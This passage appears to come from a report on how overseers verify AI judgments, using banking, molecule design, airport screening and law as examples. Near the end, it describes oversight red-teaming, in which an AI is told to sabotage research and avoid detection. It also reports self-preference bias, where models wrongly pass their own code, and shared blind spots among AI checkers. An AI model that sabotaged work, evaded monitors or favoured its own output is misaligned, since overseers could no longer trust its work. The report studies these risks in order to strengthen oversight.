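An overseer can sometimes get a similar test without a new experiment, by hiding part of the existing data. Crystallographers who study proteins have done this since 1992, when Axel Brünger proposed the free R value. They build a model of the protein's atoms and adjust it until it reproduces the measured X-ray intensities. The ordinary R value measures the remaining mismatch:

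R = sum of |observed − calculated| / sum of observed,

where the values are amplitudes, which come from the intensities. A model with many adjustable parts can reach a low R by fitting the noise, even if some of its atoms are in the wrong place.

To calculate the free R value, a crystallographer sets aside a random share of the measurements, such as 10%, fits the model to the rest, and then calculates R for the measurements set aside. If two models both have an ordinary R of 20%, but one has a free R of 24% and the other 45%, the second has probably been fitted to a lot of noise.

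The test stops working if someone tries fifty models and keeps the one with the lowest free R, because they have then used the hidden data to choose the model. It also can't distinguish between two structures that predict nearly the same measurements, so it would not have settled the lead tin antimony oxide case.

In 2019, Philipp Renz and others applied a similar idea to AI systems that design molecules. Such a system, called a generator, proposes molecules and changes them to raise their score from a second model, which predicts whether a molecule will have some desired effect. The generator may find molecules that score well only because of the second model's mistakes. Renz and others therefore proposed control scores, which come from models that aren't used to guide the generator.

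Suppose a company has tested 1,000 compounds. It trains one scoring model on 500 of them and a control model on the other 500. As a generator optimizes molecules for the first model's score, their average score from that model rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but their average control score levels off at 0.6. Most of the improvement is probably specific to the first model or its data. To find out which, the company can train a third model on the first 500 compounds with different random settings. If the third model's score also stays low, the improvement comes from quirks of the first model rather than from its data.

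Renz and others found that control scores fell behind the scores the generators were optimizing. Langevin and others replied in 2022 that the scoring models caused the gap, and that it closed with better ones. A company should therefore check that its models agree on ordinary compounds before attributing a gap to the generator. Whatever its cause, a gap is a good reason not to trust the high scores. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because all the models may reflect the same error in the original laboratory tests.

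### An exchange checks 52 accounts

In finance, the data held out for testing a model often comes from the same investigators or rules as its training data, so agreement with it is weak evidence that the model is right. In *The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024), Bellei, Xu and colleagues also asked a company with other information to check the model's judgments.

Researchers trained a model on Elliptic2, a dataset of 196 million Bitcoin transactions between 49 million clusters. A cluster is a set of addresses that probably have the same owner. The model judges subgraphs, which are small groups of linked clusters. The dataset labels a subgraph "suspicious" if it connects a known criminal source to a legitimate service. In a test, the model caught 245 of 291 suspicious subgraphs and raised 765 false alarms. But the labels are based on the assumption that such a connection is laundering, so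 the test mainly measures how well the model reproduces that rule.

The researchers then ran the model on unlabeled subgraphs and chose 52 that it considered suspicious and that ended in deposits at a particular cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange knew who owned the receiving accounts. It reviewed them using customer checks and other information that isn't on the blockchain:

| What the exchange found | Accounts |
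|---|---|
| Definite link to money laundering or fraud | 8 |
| Possible involvement in illicit activity | 6 |
| No positive sign of illicit activity | 38 |

A confirmation here means that the exchange had linked the account to crime in its own records, which is much weaker evidence than a conviction. The other 38 accounts aren't proven false alarms, since the exchange may not have known about crimes linked to them.

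Bellei and colleagues compare the 14 possible cases, 27% of the total, with all the exchange's customers, fewer than 0.1% of whom had an association with laundering or fraud. It would be fairer to compare only the eight definite cases with that figure. They make up 15% of the accounts, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 28%, which is still far above 0.1%. Some of the difference may arise because the exchange re-examined these 52 accounts but not every customer. The researchers could have controlled for this by mixing in deposits that the model classified as harmless, without telling the exchange which were which.

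Blockchain data alone can be misleading. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes a 2017 study of a pattern that researchers had suspected was laundering, in which bitcoin leaves an exchange, passes through apparently unrelated addresses, and reaches the same exchange or another. One model classified about half of the intermediate addresses as belonging to exchanges, compared with 18% of ordinary unlabeled addresses. A second model classified about 1% of the intermediate addresses that way. The evidence is mixed, but the pattern seems mostly to capture exchanges moving their own money.

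### Outcomes that the bank never learns

The exchange reviewed only accounts that the model had flagged, so it can't tell from its findings how many launderers the model missed. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes people learn, and the missing outcomes aren't a random subset.

The invented bank's original AI flagged 1,000 accounts, 800 of which launder money, and cleared 1,200 other laundering accounts. A year later, investigators have examined every flagged account and none of the cleared ones, so the bank's records identify only the 800 laundering accounts that the AI flagged. Measured against those records, the AI seems to have caught 100% of laundering accounts, but it caught only 800 of 2,000, or 40%.

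The same records can make a better AI look worse. Suppose a new system also flags 1,000 accounts:

| Accounts that the new AI flags | Number | Really launder money | Launderers in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the old AI | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Cleared by the old AI | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 400 |

The new AI is correct on 85% of its flags, compared with 80% for the old one. But if the bank treats cleared accounts as legitimate, the new AI appears to be correct on only 40%, and the bank will probably reject it. Training the new AI on these records makes the problem worse, because it learns to classify 1,200 launderers as legitimate customers.

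The bank can correct this by also investigating some cleared accounts, chosen partly at random, and treating the rest as unknown rather than legitimate. It should check accounts just below the alert threshold and those on which the two AI systems disagree. In this example, investigating 50 of the 500 disputed accounts at random would find about 45 launderers.

Outside information can also help the bank estimate what share of launderers the AI catches. Suppose the police identify 30 of the bank's customers as launderers, and the AI had flagged 15 of them. That suggests the AI catches about half. Estimates like this tend to be too high, because careless launderers are easier for both the police and the AI to find. The bank must also leave out cases that the police learned about from its own reports, since the AI will have flagged nearly all of those.

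Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If an AI predicts that an intruder will use a certain server and the security team disconnects it, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right. Where mistakes do little harm, a firm can ignore the AI's advice in a few random cases, as the car parts retailer did with its software, but a security team can't reasonably leave a server exposed to test a prediction.

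### Reference labels that are wrong

Even recorded outcomes can be wrong. Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Self Driving Datasets*, built an AI system called Starling that extracts experimental results from 22.5 million biomedical papers. They compared the extracted results with three standard datasets used to train and test models of drug molecules. The datasets record whether a molecule enters the brain, how well the body absorbs it when swallowed, and what dose is lethal. For 12.6% to 24.6% of the labeled molecules, depending on the dataset, most of the extracted results disagreed with the label.

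Some of these differences come from the conditions of the experiment rather than from errors. For lethal doses, the way the animal received the substance explained more than half of the variation between results for the same molecule, and a single label for each molecule leaves that out.

People read the papers behind the disagreements to separate errors from ambiguity. In the brain dataset, they reviewed 138 molecules and judged that the label was wrong for 98, Starling was wrong for 10, and the literature was unclear for 30. The 98 errors are 16.5% of all the molecules for which Starling had at least three results. Some are obvious. For example, the dataset lists levodopa, a standard drug for Parkinson's disease, as not entering the brain, where it has to act. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that agreed with most of Starling's results. But Starling takes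 papers' claims at face value, and its developers had an interest in finding fault with the older data.

Wrong labels limit how well an honest AI can score. Suppose a share e of yes-or-no labels is wrong and the AI's own mistakes are unrelated to them. If the AI is right with probability a, it matches the labels with probability

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

With a label error rate e of 16.5%, a perfect AI would score 83.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 76.8%. An AI that scored 95% would have to share many of the labels' mistakes, which can easily happen if it trained on data from the same source.

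Jones and colleagues found that a model's high score on such a dataset may not carry over to molecules from other sources. They trained a model on the brain dataset and gave it pairs of molecules, only one of which enters the brain. It ranked them correctly about 92% of the time on the dataset's own test molecules, but only 77% of the time on molecules from the literature. After they added results from the literature to its training data, its accuracy on the literature molecules rose to 89% and its accuracy on the dataset's own molecules barely changed. An overseer should therefore have experts re-check a sample of the reference labels, including some that agree with the AI, before treating disagreement as the AI's error.

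### When the outcome comes too late

The correction to the A-Lab paper appeared more than two years after the original. A laundering case can take as long, and by then a bank may have replaced its AI several times. The bank can test the new version on old cases with known outcomes, but only if those outcomes weren't in its training data.

People may also suffer harm before the outcome is known, as they did in Michigan. If staff had contacted the claimants and employers in 100 randomly chosen MiDAS fraud cases before collecting any penalties, the state would probably have learned years earlier that most of the accusations were wrong.

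An organisation can limit the damage by using a new AI on a small share of cases at first and taking reversible steps, such as delaying a payment instead of closing an account. It can also watch for early signs of mistakes, such as successful appeals, although these cover only people who know how to appeal.

Comparing judgments with outcomes doesn't work well for rare disasters. Suppose a company lets an AI approve changes to its login system and detects no break-ins for 12 months. If the risk is the same every month and the company would have noticed any break-in, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 22% a month.

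## Combining checks and testing whether they catch errors

When outcomes take years to arrive, a bank can test its checks sooner by adding cases with known answers to reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them, and counting how many errors they catch. The results also help the bank decide which checks to combine and how to divide its effort between them.

### Planted threats in airport luggage

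Many airports continually test their screeners with planted threats. In threat-image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was planted. The planted images also give screeners more to find, which counters the tendency to miss rare items.

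*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. As long as screeners missed more than a tenth of the images, about 100 images per person were enough to sort the screeners roughly into better and worse groups. Decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, need more precise scores, which took between 159 and 324 images per screener, depending on the half-year.

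The number rose over time because screeners caught more and more of the images, until many scores were too close to tell apart. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had improved or had just got used to the images.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners caught the item 79% of the time, a lower rate than for planted images. Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in the covert tests. So planted cases can show which reviewers are better, but they overstate how many real threats a team finds.

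Part of the reason is that some planted images look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) put the share at about one in six in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In their experiment with 83 screeners, only the odd angles made threats easier to spot. They estimate that without images with odd angles, the miss rate at the airport they studied would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Most of the gap therefore probably has other causes.

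### Why planted cases may be too easy

A bank can make a planted case from the file of a confirmed launderer by changing the names and account numbers and removing the notes that investigators added later. Somebody then has to intercept the investigator's report before it goes to the authorities. A software team that plants a flaw has to make sure it never reaches customers.

Confirmed launderers will usually be easier to detect than the ones a bank misses, because somebody has already caught them. Similarly, developers can plant only the flaws they think of. In the vacation-program experiment, a firm that planted only SQL injections would have badly overestimated its reviewers, who mostly missed the unchecked number.

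This matters most when a team uses planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain, a method software testers call error seeding. Suppose a team plants 20 flaws in a program, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If reviewers found the same share of real flaws as planted ones, the program had 40 real flaws and 10 remain. But if the real flaws are harder to find and reviewers found only half of them, the program had 60 and 30 remain.

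### Collections of annotated flaws

An overseer can also test a critic or a group of reviewers on published cases before relying on them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five sets of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it.

This lets us score separately whether a reviewer notices that a solution is flawed and whether they can identify the flaw. In one test, models and human experts read arguments about whether a program was correct. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model identified the mistake 77% of the time and the experts 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, the figures fell to 40% and 26%. Some of that drop may be because experts disagree about how to describe such a mistake. Still,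 a bank should count a planted case as caught only if the investigator says what is wrong with it. It should also plant a few alerts that name a real launderer but cite the wrong transfers.

Models made some of the errors in the collection unintentionally, while experts or models wrote others on purpose. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may differ from the errors a deceptive AI would make. None of the five sets covers payments or computer networks, so a bank would have to build its own. It should keep that set private, because a model that has trained on the test cases may recognise them.

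### Learning from errors that escaped

Real errors that got past every check are the best guide to what to plant next. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies keep a record of them. For a random selection of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, the company would note:

- whether a person reviewed the work, how, and with how much help from AI
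- what defects it turned out to have, and how severe they were
- whether someone found each defect during review, after review, or only once the work was in use

It would then report how common defects are and how long they take to find, separately for each level of severity.

Suppose the invented bank learns from the police that it cleared 40 customers who were laundering money. Nobody had looked at 28 of them after the AI cleared them. Investigators had examined the other 12 and found nothing. More sampling or a lower threshold might have caught some of the 28, but it wouldn't have helped with the 12, so the bank has to find out what the investigators lacked. A similar review traced most of the first reversed findings by investigators in Michigan to averaged wages.

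Chan and colleagues report no results for their proposal, and they point out several difficulties. People may disagree about what counts as a defect, and a company's existing tests may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones. The records also arrive late. For an earlier warning, they propose oversight red-teaming. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes it, a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether its everyday oversight systems would catch the sabotage. This is closer to a covert test than to a planted image, because the AI is trying to avoid detection.

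### Checks that share a blind spot

A second check helps less if it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose an AI critic and investigators each miss 30% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case only 9% of the time. But suppose 15% of all bad cases are invisible to both, perhaps because the money moved through another bank. Each then misses another 15% of all bad cases, and if these misses are independent among the remaining cases, they overlap in about 2.6% of all bad cases. In total, about 18% of bad cases get past both checks, twice as many as if all the misses were independent.

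Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checks miss shares p and q of bad cases, and r is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent. In the example it is about 0.41.

Correlations between AI models can be almost that high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 30% of errors would together miss 17%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli calculates that the panel was equivalent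 to about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6.

That study counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Some of the questions were debatable, so the models may occasionally have had good reason to disagree. But exam-style questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

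Buying the second model from a different developer may only slightly reduce how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that label claims true or false based on each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a bank should choose a second model based on its measured accuracy and how often it accepts the same false claims as the first, not just on who developed it.

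They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The bank asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "account A sent more than it received" and "account A did not send more than it received". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they share an error. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they both also accept the true one. The test exposes those six shared errors but misses the other four, because a model can accept a false claim and reject its opposite without contradicting itself.

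### AI that checks its own work

A model that checks its own work may be especially likely to repeat its mistake. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the actual results. Most models were more likely to wrongly predict that code would pass if they had written it themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.8 times as likely to make this error for its own code as for code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely, but it rarely made errors, judging correctly 97% of the time overall. In a separate test on written instructions, a vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

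*Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that some of this favoritism is a preference for a certain style of code. Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but the other two judges, including DeepSeek, also preferred Claude's code 63% to 64% of the time. Claude tended to choose whichever solution had documentation, and no model significantly preferred its own code once the researchers had given all the code the same surface style.

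In that study, the question was which of two solutions was better, whereas Pombal and colleagues tested whether faulty code would pass, so both findings may be right. Hiding comments from a critic is easy and may remove the stylistic part of the bias. It won't help if the critic misunderstands the task in the same way the author did, so the author shouldn't be the only critic.

The safest pairs of checks use different evidence, such as a program that reads the ledger and a phone call to the supplier. The bank can test any pair by running each check separately on the same 100 planted cases. If each check misses 30 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about nine of the same cases. If both miss 18, the bank should find out what those 18 have in common. The bank also has to count false alarms, because two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of its sound accounts could together add almost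 40,000.

### Dividing 300 examinations

Of the 1,000 accounts that the invented bank's original AI flagged, 800 launder money. Suppose 400 of the 1,200 launderers it cleared are among the 10,000 cleared accounts with the highest scores. Suppose also that investigators recognise 80% of the launderers they examine and never accuse a sound customer. The bank might divide a month's 300 examinations like this, with all the cases in one queue and the AI's verdicts hidden:

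| Cases | Examinations | What the bank can expect in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts | 180 | About 115 launderers caught |
| High-scored cleared accounts | 60 | About two launderers caught, and a test of the threshold |
| Random draws from the other cleared accounts | 30 | A 1% chance of catching a launderer, but a 79% chance of drawing an account affected by a fault that hits 5% of them |
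| Planted cases | 30 | A rough measure of how many launderers investigators recognise |

The random draws are a poor way to catch launderers, but their purpose is to reveal large failures that nobody expected, such as a branch whose transfers never reached the AI. If a fault affects only 1% of accounts, 360 draws over a year have a 97% chance of including at least one of those accounts.

The planted cases help correct the AI's apparent false alarm rate. Investigators will confirm about 115 of the 180 flagged accounts and dismiss 65, so the rate seems to be 36%. But if they catch only 24 of the 30 planted launderers, or 80%, then about 144 of the 180 accounts really launder money, and the true rate is 20%. One month's figure is imprecise, since catching 24 out of 30 is consistent with a catch rate anywhere from 61% to 92%. After a year of similar results, the range would be about 76% to 84%.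 If real launderers are harder to recognise than planted ones, the AI's false alarm rate is even lower than the corrected figure.

Examining the other groups slows work on the flagged accounts. If the bank spent those 120 examinations on flagged accounts instead, it would catch about 77 more launderers a month and finish the queue in just over three months rather than five and a half. A bank with an urgent backlog could reasonably start with 240 flagged accounts and move examinations to the other groups as the queue shrinks. It shouldn't drop those groups entirely, because it would then have no way to notice the 1,200 misses.

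The bank should also use the results to adjust its plan. If the high-scored accounts keep producing two launderers a month, the threshold is too high. If investigators start missing half the planted cases, the bank should fix that before it trusts its other figures.

### Which checks suit which claim

Each kind of claim in an alert needs its own pair of checks.

| Claim | First check | Second check | Sign of failure |
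|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists, such as a ring or a bug | A certificate, or a command that reproduces the bug | An expert's review of the definition | The checker accepts a deliberately false certificate, or innocent accounts meet the definition |
| Something is absent, as in a cleared account or secure code | A certificate of absence if there is one, otherwise a sample weighted toward likely misses | A critic from another developer | Reviewers miss planted cases, or real ones come to light later |
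| A total or majority over many records | Random checks of the underlying facts | Cross-examination by a second AI | Changing a few facts reverses the answer |
| A score or ranking | Outcomes for many cases, including some that the AI cleared | A comparison with a simple baseline | Accounts scored 0.7 launder money much more or less than 70% of the time |
| A prediction about a molecule or material | An experiment on randomly chosen predictions | The same experiment on the choices of a crude rule | The AI does no better than the rule |
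| Intent | Invoices, interviews or other outside evidence | Decomposition, with a second person answering the hardest questions separately | Reviewers consult only what the AI saw, or barely agree more than chance |

Most rows don't include debate because the experiments support a single critique more strongly. A bank that has tested debate on its own cases could also use it to judge intent, where two sides may bring up different evidence.

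### When no arrangement is good enough

More review won't make an AI's verdict reliable if a necessary fact isn't in any record the bank can get, if every available check uses the same faulty data, or if an error is so rare and damaging that no practical sample would find it in time. In these cases, the overseer has to change what action follows from the verdict.

One option is to limit what the AI may decide. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests this for banks that urgently need a model before they finish testing it. A software firm might let an AI approve changes to a help page but not to its login system. Another option is to delay the consequences of the AI's decisions, as Michigan could have done with its penalties.

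A third option is to take a step the bank can undo, such as holding an account's outgoing payments instead of closing the account. This works only if somebody reviews the hold soon. If the bank put holds on all 1,000 flagged accounts and reviewed 180 a month, the last customers would wait more than five months, and 200 of the 1,000 are innocent. The bank should therefore place only as many holds as it can review within a few days, or let each hold expire unless an investigator renews it.

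Nobody can undo a leak of customer data or a dose of a drug that a patient has already taken. If the checks are weak and the harm would be permanent, the AI can suggest where people should look, but they need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI before they act.

### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the Act doesn't specify well how much overseers have to understand. The Act also doesn't set the share of errors they must catch, so a company could give its staff an override button without finding out whether they use it when they should.

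These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include decisions about public benefits, like those MiDAS made. A bank's system for detecting money laundering may well fall outside the list.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued guidance on banks' models. It excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving each bank to choose suitable controls for those systems. The guidance would cover the invented bank's detector, which only scores accounts, but not a language model that explains the detector's alerts. For the models it covers, it recommends comparing results with real outcomes, having independent experts challenge the model, and considering the combined risk from models that rely on the same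 data or assumptions and so may share blind spots. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with other regulators. Its bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. The bulletin said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

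Examiners may ask about those kinds anyway. OCC (2026) has a separate framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its term for AI, in areas such as payments and fraud detection. The framework covers agents and has sections on human control, testing and independent challenge. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published the questions examiners may ask and the documents they may request. A bank will be able to answer those questions much more easily if it has records of its planted cases and escaped errors.
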